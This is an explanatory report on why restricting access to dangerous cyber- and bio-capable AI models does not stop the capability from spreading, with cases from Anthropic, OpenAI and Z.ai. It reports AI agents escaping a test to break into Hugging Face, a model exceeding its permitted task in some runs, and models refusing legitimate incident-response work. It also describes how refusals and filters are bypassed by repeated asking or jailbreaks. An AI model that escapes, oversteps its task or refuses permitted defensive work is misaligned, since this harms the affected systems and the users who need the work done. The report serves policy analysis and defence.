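# Access control and capability control in dual-use AI: why restricting who can use a model does not stop others building similar capabilities

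## Controlling a model and controlling a capability

Access control and capability control are two ways of limiting the harm people can do with AI. Access control means deciding who may use a particular model, and for what. Capability control means limiting whether, when or how widely an ability exists in any model, whoever built it. A developer can control access to its own model for as long as it keeps the model on its own computers, but this does not let it limit the abilities of its rivals' models.

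In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and offered it only to trusted defenders of critical software. By September anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. On one test of building cyberattacks, Anthropic counted 50 successes for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview, each in 410 attempts (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026).

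Anthropic's restriction covered Mythos Preview and could not have covered anything else. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, say in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Anthropic expected the capability to spread to many other models and restricted its own to give defenders a head start.

### Basic terms

A *dual-use* ability can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A model that can find bugs in a large program helps the maintainer who wants to fix them and the attacker who wants to exploit them. In biology, the usual example is virology. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues pointed out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that knowing how viruses work helps students and people who fight disease, and might help a bioterrorist, so a developer that removes this knowledge from a model takes it away from all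 of them.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were at the frontier in cyber in April 2026, with some of the largest jumps in ability the institute had seen since it began testing. But a model can have a dangerous ability without being a frontier model, and this matters most in biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins. Training it took about 10^20 arithmetic operations, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 in the same year. The paper warns that similar tools could matter a great deal for bioweapons.

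A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*. Users can access a *closed model* only through a service that its developer or a partner runs, often an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another).

*Safeguards* are the refusals a developer trains into a model, together with the filters, monitoring and account bans it puts around the model to prevent misuse. A filter might block requests for attack code or requests about making a virus more dangerous. Most of these measures depend on the model being closed because, as AISI explains, monitoring, filtering and banning need somebody between the user and the weights. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but whoever holds the weights can often undo them easily. Sometimes repeating the request is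 enough. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

*Post-training* is the training a developer does after the initial training on large amounts of text, often by trial and reward on tasks. It can add an ability or remove one, so a developer might use it to make a model forget virology. Reports differ on how Z.ai's GLM-5.3 learned to hack. KrASIA, which covers Asian technology companies, reports that Z.ai did not train it as a dedicated cybersecurity model and that the skill appeared as the company expanded trial-and-reward training on long software-engineering tasks. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by practicing on cyber tasks. The two accounts could both be true if GLM-5.3 is a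 general model whose training included some cyber exercises. If KrASIA's account is even partly right, a developer cannot avoid the dangerous skill just by leaving hacking out of the training, because ordinary programming practice also develops it.

An *exploit* is working code that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not permit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes in its analysis of Mythos Preview that finding a flaw and building an exploit are separate tasks, and that an attacker must do both. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that the model could turn a flaw into a small building block of an attack and join such blocks into a complete chain. They name this ability as a primary reason Anthropic restricted the launch. Biology has no exact equivalent, but there is a similar gap between knowing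 that a pathogen is dangerous and having a procedure that produces it.

### Who has the ability

Take a model M with a dangerous ability C, say the ability to write working exploits for a web browser. Access control governs the users of M. Capability control governs the set of all actors who have C at time t, which one can write as

H(C, t) = approved users ∪ intruders ∪ builders ∪ downloaders

where

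- *approved users* have permission to use M for C, and include the developer's own staff;
- *intruders* get C out of M without permission, through a stolen account, a false identity, a trick that defeats the safeguards, or theft of the weights;
- *builders* train a model of their own that has C;
- *downloaders* take the weights of a model with C that somebody else has published.

The sign ∪ means "together with". The groups overlap; for example, a bank may have permission to use M and also run a downloaded model in its own data centre. A builder may sell access to its model on whatever terms it likes, which adds its customers to the set.

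Pilz and colleagues arrive at much the same list from the economics of training. In their basic model, actors gain capabilities only by training AI systems themselves. As training gets cheaper, a "Capability X" that only the largest investor could afford at the start becomes affordable for a mid-sized company and eventually for an individual. They then relax the assumption so that actors can also gain capabilities by paying for an API, downloading published weights, or stealing weights.

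M's developer can act directly on approved users, by choosing them, and on intruders, by checking identities, watching for misuse and guarding the weights. It can affect builders and downloaders only indirectly, by keeping its training methods secret and by withholding M's answers from rivals who would use them for distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. These measures may slow a rival down, but they give M's developer no say over what the rival does with a finished model. Axios reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and meanwhile offered the model to selected security partners. That was also access control, but Z.ai applied it to its own model and decided when it would end. ARI's *After Mythos*, a policy commentary on the Anthropic launch, makes the general point that existing rules and commitments mostly address what one developer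 does with its own technology, while abilities spread through published research, open weights and unauthorized distillation.

Suppose 1,000 groups want C. M's developer approves 50 of them, and 10 more get in with stolen passwords, so the restriction keeps C from 940. Six months later, another developer publishes the weights of a model with C, and 600 of the 940 have the hardware and skill to run it. The restriction on M now keeps C from at most 340 groups, even though M's developer has made no mistake since and still has only 50 groups on its list. If a cloud company offers the open-weight model as a service, the remaining 340 will no longer need their own hardware.

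People can also move between groups, sometimes quickly. Bernardi and colleagues cite the case of Meta's Llama model. In 2023 Meta gave the model's weights to researchers who asked for them, and within a week somebody had leaked the weights online. Meta had chosen its approved users, but any of them could make the weights available to everyone else. AISI describes the loss of control after a leak or open release as permanent, since people can copy the weights, pass them on and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. The trade publication SecureWorld argues in its *Alert* on Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 that this loss of control should worry security teams more than the narrowing gap in ability does.

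This argument depends on naming the capability precisely. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 and rated its cyber ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, but its overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. "An equivalent model" therefore has no single meaning. A rival can build a model that is capable of browser exploits but well behind on everything else, and an attacker needs only the narrow ability.

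### Other meanings of "capability control"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase "capability control" differently in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He meant limiting what an AI system can do, so that it cannot harm people even if its goals are bad. His methods include confining the system to a sealed environment and deliberately keeping it weak, which he contrasted with shaping the system's goals. Bostrom was discussing harm caused by the system's own behavior, whereas this report is about people misusing a capable model, which they could do even if the model followed instructions perfectly.

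Engineers also use "controlling a capability" to mean removing it from one model. *Unlearning*, for example, is training intended to erase a body of knowledge such as virology. A user who obtains the weights cannot simply switch it off, as they could a filter. But unlearning changes only the model it is applied to. If M's developer erases C from M and a rival trains C into another model, H(C, t) still contains the rival and its users.

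Bernardi and colleagues use the term "capability-modifying", which is easily confused with capability control. It describes any intervention that affects either the *development* of an AI capability or its *diffusion* to users, and they put staged release, API-only access and banning abusive customers under diffusion. Their category therefore includes both access control and capability control. They contrast it with *adaptation*, which is everything society does to reduce the damage once a capability has spread as far as it will.

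### GPT-2 and structured access

The practice of holding back a language model for fear of misuse goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The full model had 1.5 billion weights, but OpenAI published only a version with less than a tenth as many because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, watching for abuse between releases. Under this approach, called *staged release*, everyone would eventually get the full model.

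In August 2019, before OpenAI had released the full-size GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published a replica of the same size. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, whereas its 2023 report on GPT-4 contained almost none. The GPT-2 details made replication much easier, so OpenAI was helping others build a similar model during the months when it restricted access to its own by withholding the weights.

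Staged release ends with the weights being made public. In 2022, the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane described an alternative called *structured access*. The developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model, typically through a cloud service, with limits on what they may do with it. The developer also has to stop users from getting around those limits by modifying or reconstructing the model. Most of the leading American companies now offer their strongest models in roughly this way. Shevlane said the aim was to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible while leaving safe ones available. But structured access controls one model at a time, so it can achieve that aim only as long as nobody outside the arrangement has a comparable model.

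### What the argument supports

Restricting a model delays the spread of its capabilities and limits who can use them in the meantime. But a restricted launch should not be treated as a permanent solution, because others can still build or download models with similar capabilities. ARI calls Anthropic's decision commendable but says it does not amount to a governance scheme, since little would compel the next developer to do the same.

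A bolder conclusion is tempting: if others will build the thing anyway, restriction is useless. This does not follow. It would follow if others already had C on the day the restriction began, or if a delay were worth nothing. In the Mythos case the first condition fails, at least on Anthropic's evidence. GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026 and was probably the strongest open-weight model of its day, could not complete any of the sampled attacks on an internal Anthropic benchmark of which GLM-5.3 later completed 4 per cent, as Kumari reports. So for some months the group of downloaders, for that particular ability, was probably empty. As for the second condition, Fasano and colleagues say that the approved users of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That is the company's own figure and a count of flaws found rather than flaws repaired, but it is hard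 to read it as nothing. (The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability the *adaptation buffer*.)

Restricting access may also keep some value after others have gained a particular ability. The efficiency gains that let smaller actors catch up also let the largest developers go further, so in the model of Pilz and colleagues, the leaders keep reaching new abilities first. Each new ability brings a new decision about who gets access. Pilz and colleagues add that if performance reaches a ceiling, followers close the gap, and defenders can no longer count on having the better model.

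The value of a delay also depends on what defenders can do with it, and they may be able to do more in cybersecurity than in biology. A software company that learns of a flaw can write a patch. In biology, Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein predictor would easily yield cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. Restricting access for some months would still mean fewer people could attempt a biological attack during that time, but the world might be little better prepared when the restriction stopped mattering.

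## How access to a dangerous model is restricted

Developers rarely rely on a single restriction, because each kind fails differently. They can choose which organizations may use a model, check who each user is, give different users different permissions, filter their requests, monitor what they do, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI combined these restrictions in several ways for their strongest cyber models.

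### Vetting organizations

Anthropic used the strictest method for Mythos Preview, giving it only to organizations it had picked, through a program called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source code, test compiled programs, and simulate attacks on their systems. Anthropic covered up to $100 million of this usage.

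In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many work in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those with access.

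Vetting keeps out anonymous users and ordinary criminals, who would struggle to pose as a water company. It requires the developer to have people who can judge applicants, and every approved organization to control its own staff and passwords. Glasswing had few other safeguards to catch a mistake. According to a digest of the model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), also titled *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's classifiers monitored partners' exchanges for misuse but did not block them. Classifiers are automated checks that sort requests or answers into harmless and suspicious.

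Vetting by hand is also slow. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. After the June expansion, it had admitted about 200, at most 0.1% of them.

### Checking identities

In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which automates part of the access process to try to reach more people. Individual security workers verify their identity on a website, and companies apply through an OpenAI representative. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that by April OpenAI was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI said it wanted objective criteria, including the "know your customer" checks that banks use, so that both small and large defenders could qualify.

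Identity checks make misuse riskier, since OpenAI knows whom to ban, and make it harder for a banned user to return under a new account, though a verified user can still have bad intentions. Both effects disappear if someone else takes over the account, so OpenAI tightened its login rules as the models improved. From June it required individual users of its most permissive models to have logins that resist phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords), and from September it required physical security keys for all individual accounts in the program. For its latest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts automated requests only from networks it has approved, so a thief with a stolen API key would also need access to the customer's network.

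These precautions address a real problem. Unauthorized users have reached Mythos despite Anthropic's vetting.

### Tiers of permission

A developer that knows who its users are can give them different permissions. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access OpenAI offered in May 2026. Everyone got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals for work such as analyzing malware or checking a patch. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less. OpenAI did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

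OpenAI shows how the model versions differ using a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. If a user asks for a working exploit to confirm that a patch holds, the standard model refuses and the verified defender's version writes one. If the user then asks to run the exploit against a live server, the verified defender's version refuses and GPT-5.5-Cyber complies. The request includes an address but no evidence that the user owns the server, so OpenAI has to establish that the user is trustworthy when it approves the account, or catch the misuse afterwards.

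In August OpenAI reorganized the program under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that normally surround it. Daybreak Red gives security testers models trained specifically for cyber work. Anthropic adopted a similar structure in October, when it merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) lists three tiers:

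- *Defense Access* covers investigating incidents, analyzing malware and validating flaws. Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days.
- *Red Team Access* adds simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test. Reviews can take weeks, and individual researchers cannot apply.
- *Specialized Access* has the fewest blocks. It is for organizations that test systems such as power grids, aircraft and payments between banks, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier.

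OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how much difference each access tier makes. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reported how often its models respond to a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multistage cyber operations five times each.

| Developer | Access | Model | Result |
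|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public | GPT-5.6 Sol | Responds to 1.5% of requests |
| OpenAI | Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | Responds to 2.0% of requests |
| OpenAI | Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Responds to 95.0% of requests |
| Anthropic | Public | Claude Opus 5.5 | Completes 0 of 50 attempts |
| Anthropic | Defense Access | Claude Opus 5.5 | Completes 4 of 50 attempts |
| Anthropic | Red Team Access | Claude Opus 5.5 | Completes 34 of 50 attempts |

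The table does not show which company is stricter, because OpenAI measured whether the model responded and Anthropic measured whether an operation succeeded. But in both cases nearly all of the change comes at the tier for professionals hired to attack systems. A defender who passes the lower check gets very little extra help with attacks. The lower tier is meant to work this way, but it is a problem for a defender who needs to know whether a flaw is exploitable.

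The figures come from the companies and cover only requests that a cautious developer would want to block. They don't measure how often the lower tiers block a hospital's security team reading its own logs.

### Filters and trained refusals

In June 2026, Anthropic introduced Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked or limited it in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as the same underlying model. The public model therefore has the same dangerous capabilities, and its safeguards have to prevent people from using them.

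Safeguards can have very little effect on ordinary users. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 75.3 per cent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. Legitimate security work is harder to separate from attacks, because a defender and an attacker may send the same request. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level cyber abilities to everyone. Fable 5 came out about a week later with broad, imprecise filters. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, who said the company was being deliberately conservative and that the filters would also route some legitimate security work away from the model.

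Filters around a model and the refusals trained into it are separate obstacles, so removing the filters may not make the model respond. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but by OpenAI's figures the response rate on the hardest requests rises only from 1.5 to 2.0 per cent, because the model itself still refuses. OpenAI had to train another model to reach 95 per cent. An earlier cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, responded to only 57.3 per cent of these requests, and security researchers complained about the refusals.

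Filters fail against persistence. Suppose a filter catches 99 per cent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times gets at least one request through with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If a filter misses 1 per cent of dangerous requests and the developer bans an account after five blocked requests, an attacker with one account has a chance of 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 per cent, of getting a request through. An attacker who can open 20 accounts gets 100 attempts, which raises the chance to 63 per cent. Even a good filter therefore needs somebody to notice the blocked requests, and bans need identity checks that make new accounts hard to get. This calculation treats attempts as independent, but an attacker learns from each refusal and a trick that works once may work again, so the true odds are probably worse for the developer.

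Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every *jailbreak* (a way of getting around the safeguards). With Fable 5, it aimed to make narrow jailbreaks not very useful and broad ones very hard to find, and to catch successful ones through monitoring. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and by June 12 no tester had found a jailbreak that unlocked cyber abilities in general.

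### Monitoring and withdrawal

A developer needs records of what users ask in order to monitor them. Anthropic keeps Fable and Mythos conversations for 30 days by default, and says the policy puts it at some disadvantage with customers. Many companies have contracts that require an AI provider to store nothing, because their requests contain trade secrets or personal data. Records of a security team's requests may include a list of unfixed flaws in its own systems.

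OpenAI may limit its permissive models for customers who want no data retention, especially those who reach the model through another company's platform, where OpenAI cannot easily see who is asking or why. Anthropic requires customers to link their account on each cloud platform before they apply to its verification program, according to the program's help page. Anthropic has also announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that runs automated monitoring on records stored in the customer's own cloud. In the meantime, some organizations that already had permission to use Anthropic's strongest models without data retention can keep it. These exceptions make commercial sense, but they make it harder for Anthropic to monitor a few users of very capable models.

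GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to select Daybreak Red customers on November 5, 2026, has the most elaborate monitoring so far. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. The safeguards include cyber-specific monitoring, checks on whether the model's behavior matches the user's permissions, and limits on requests that could severely harm essential services, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The software also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behavior, according to the trade publication CyberScoop, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

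Some of this monitoring looks for unauthorised actions by the model rather than by the customer. In OpenAI's tests without special safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went beyond its permitted task in 5.51 per cent of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07 per cent. Vetting customers does not prevent this, because the model can move into somebody else's systems during a job that an honest tester started.

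Withdrawing access is the last layer. It works only if the developer has noticed the abuse and still controls every copy of the model. It stops future use, but the user keeps any exploits they have already saved.

### How the designs differ

Glasswing and Fable 5 restricted access in nearly opposite ways. Glasswing let in very few organizations and blocked almost nothing they did, so the main danger was a bad partner or a stolen account. Anthropic could know each partner, however, because there were so few. Fable 5 let in nearly everyone but blocked whole areas of work. Any member of the public who hears about a working Fable 5 jailbreak could use it, and Anthropic has no prior relationship with most of these people.

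Trusted Access for Cyber lies in between, and its tiers limit the damage from a mistaken approval. If OpenAI wrongly approves someone for the middle tier, that person must still get past further safeguards to attack a live target with the model. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group, as Anthropic had done with Glasswing, but kept filters and monitoring on those users. It planned to extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks.

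A developer can also provide the results of a model's work without giving users unrestricted access to the model. In August Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches, and said it would soon supply the model to partners' defense tools (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). This may be enough for customers who want flaws fixed, but those who want to simulate an attack need more access.

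Anthropic and OpenAI have both extended restricted access to biology. Researchers can apply through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program for abilities that Fable blocks, and OpenAI has a biology model called GPT-Rosalind. The access tiers used in cybersecurity do not fit biology as well. A developer can tell a cybersecurity customer to test only its own systems, and can sometimes check that it does. A question about how a virus spreads has no equivalent of an authorized target, so the developer has to judge the biologist and their institution more than the request.

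### The government as gatekeeper

A government can overrule the developer's choice of users. The White House objected to wider access to Mythos. Then, on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department directive that suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The department issued the order under export-control law, which governs the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

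Anthropic shut both models down for every customer, including Americans, although the order was aimed at foreigners. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says this was necessary to ensure compliance. The statement does not explain why a partial shutdown was impossible, but the likely reason is that a company with hundreds of millions of users knows roughly where they are and seldom knows their citizenship. Location would not have been enough to apply the order, which covered a French engineer in Texas but not an American in Paris. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter.

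Anthropic said the letter cited national security but gave no details. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, known flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 27 it let a set of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, MeriTalk reported. Three days later the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government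 standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. Anthropic also promised new classifiers for harmful cyber requests. While it refined them, some routine coding work would go to its weaker Opus model.

Whether the directive kept a dangerous ability from anyone depends on the ability. For the one in the demonstration, finding minor known flaws, Anthropic's objection seems right. A foreign user who lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 could use GPT-5.5 that same evening. The directive removed one source of C but left the membership of H(C, t) almost unchanged.

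But the government may have worried that a narrow jailbreak could be an early sign of a broad one. Anthropic built the Fable models to offer Mythos-level capability behind safeguards, and a broad jailbreak would have exposed that capability, which was still scarce in June. GPT-5.5 was also at the cyber frontier, but it had its own safeguards, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 was still well short of that level. On this reading, the order protected a capability that people could not simply download.

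There is no public evidence of a broad jailbreak, but there is little public evidence of any kind, and most of it comes from the company that the order shut down. Even so, the order was badly suited to the problem. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, who would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to apply the restriction on foreigners as written. The promised classifiers address the jailbreak directly, without a rule about nationality.

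The order also did diplomatic damage. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had extended Glasswing to organizations in more than 15 countries, reasoning that attacks on their code would endanger millions of people. The order barred all the foreign partners from using Mythos 5, and access was at first restored only to Americans.

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also warned that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers could release almost no new models. The warning is self-interested, but it follows from Anthropic's view that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks.

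### Defenders who are left out

The best-known case of a restriction hurting a defender came in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's and had escaped from a test. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first tried leading models through commercial services, but the services blocked the analysis because it involved submitting real attack commands and exploit code.

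*Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that models refused to help Hugging Face with its incident response because their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. The disclosure does not name the models that refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account of the incident, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

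The case became an argument about policy almost immediately. Fortune (2026) noted that the choice of a Chinese model received more attention than the attack did. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that the incident was the strongest argument yet that unequal access to models makes software less secure. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Less than three weeks earlier, the administration he advised had lifted its own ban on Fable 5.

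Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own hardware before an attack, partly because running one locally had kept attacker data and stolen credentials from leaving its systems. That benefit would have remained even if the commercial filters had worked perfectly.

Sacks has a point about log analysis, because blocking a closed model from reading attack logs protects nobody and slows defenders if anyone can download another model that reads them. This does not apply to building exploits at the level of Mythos, which no open-weight model was known to be able to do in July. A sensible filter would therefore loosen for each task once open-weight models can do it, and stay strict for the rest. Developers would have to keep testing rivals' models to know which tasks those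 models can do.

Developers offer verification programs to give defenders access to help that filters would otherwise block. Anthropic's Defense Access tier now covers incident investigation and malware analysis, the kind of work its filters reportedly blocked in July. But an application takes a few days, and the intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Defenders therefore have to enroll before they need help, and the smallest organizations are the least likely to have done so.

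Defenders who enrol may still be refused. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, August 2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. In November, some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue still left them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's 2.0 per cent figure supports their claim that Daybreak Blue is still limited. Whether attackers are better off depends on how capable the stripped model is, because a weak model that always complies can be less useful than a strong one that sometimes refuses.

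### Who decides

Restricting access also gives a few companies power over everyone who wants to use their models. In June, Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity and reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The launch partners Anthropic chose included companies that sell security products. Competitors without the model had to sell against companies that were using the best bug-finding tool in existence.

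The companies can reply that somebody has to choose who gets access, since the alternatives in April were to release Mythos Preview to everybody or to nobody. They have also tried to reduce the advantage of large firms. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organizations and lets maintainers apply for access, and OpenAI backs a $1 billion program that subsidizes access for government agencies and essential services with little money. These subsidies help approved users pay, but not an independent researcher who wants Red Team Access, which Anthropic gives only to organizations.

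In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and the public sector might be best suited to run large security projects of this kind in the medium term. In October, Anthropic was still handling admissions itself, with the US government involved at the top tier. A European grid operator that wants the fewest restrictions when testing its own network therefore has to pass a review by an American company and the American government.

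## How other developers reach the same capability independently

A developer can produce an exploit-writing model unintentionally and without copying anything from Anthropic. Every large AI company wants its models to program well, and much of that skill carries over to hacking. Training a model to any given level of capability also keeps getting cheaper.

### Hacking as a by-product of coding

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. They say its cyber abilities followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and that the same improvements made it better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

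The way they search for flaws helps explain this, because it is much like how a programmer tracks down an ordinary bug. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and give the model a prompt of about a paragraph, asking it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where it might fail, runs the program to test the guess, and adds debugging code if it needs to see more. It then either reports that it found nothing or supplies an input that demonstrates the flaw.

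The model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and records in a table which slice owns each part of the picture. In that table, the number 65,535 means "no slice here". Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so this normally causes no trouble. But if somebody builds a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them has the number 65,535, and FFmpeg treats an empty place as part of that slice and writes outside its allotted memory. A maintainer would have to work this out to fix the flaw. Turning it into an attack would take further work, which Carlini and colleagues expect to be hard in this case.

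AI models could find bugs before they could write exploits, and the second ability came abruptly. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits and got partway on 29 more. Only a month before announcing Mythos Preview, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

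Pilz and colleagues help explain such jumps by distinguishing a model's *performance*, such as its accuracy at predicting text, from its *capabilities*, the problems it can solve in the real world. A capability may appear suddenly even though performance rises continuously. A developer that sees steady progress in coding may therefore get little warning before its model starts producing working exploits.

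The by-product claim relies on Anthropic's own account, which does not rule out that some of the programming tasks were security exercises. But if the claim is even roughly right, other developers who pursue the same general improvements are presumably developing similar capabilities, as ARI argues. Few companies would limit their models' coding ability to avoid this while their rivals did not.

### GPT-5.5

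Anthropic had estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model comparable to Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7, 2026. About three weeks later, on April 30, AISI published its results for the first rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The main test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and beat Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking puzzles.

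Ten attempts are too few to rank two models this close together. The result also depends on which version of each model AISI tested. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10. The newer version also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before. In AISI's collection of shorter tasks, both models solved nearly all of the longest ones, so those tasks could no longer show which model was better.

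The simulations are also easier than a real attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the networks had no active defenders, that the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and that AISI gave them initial access to the network. So the tests show that two companies had models able to attack small, weakly defended networks, but not that the two models were equal at everything.

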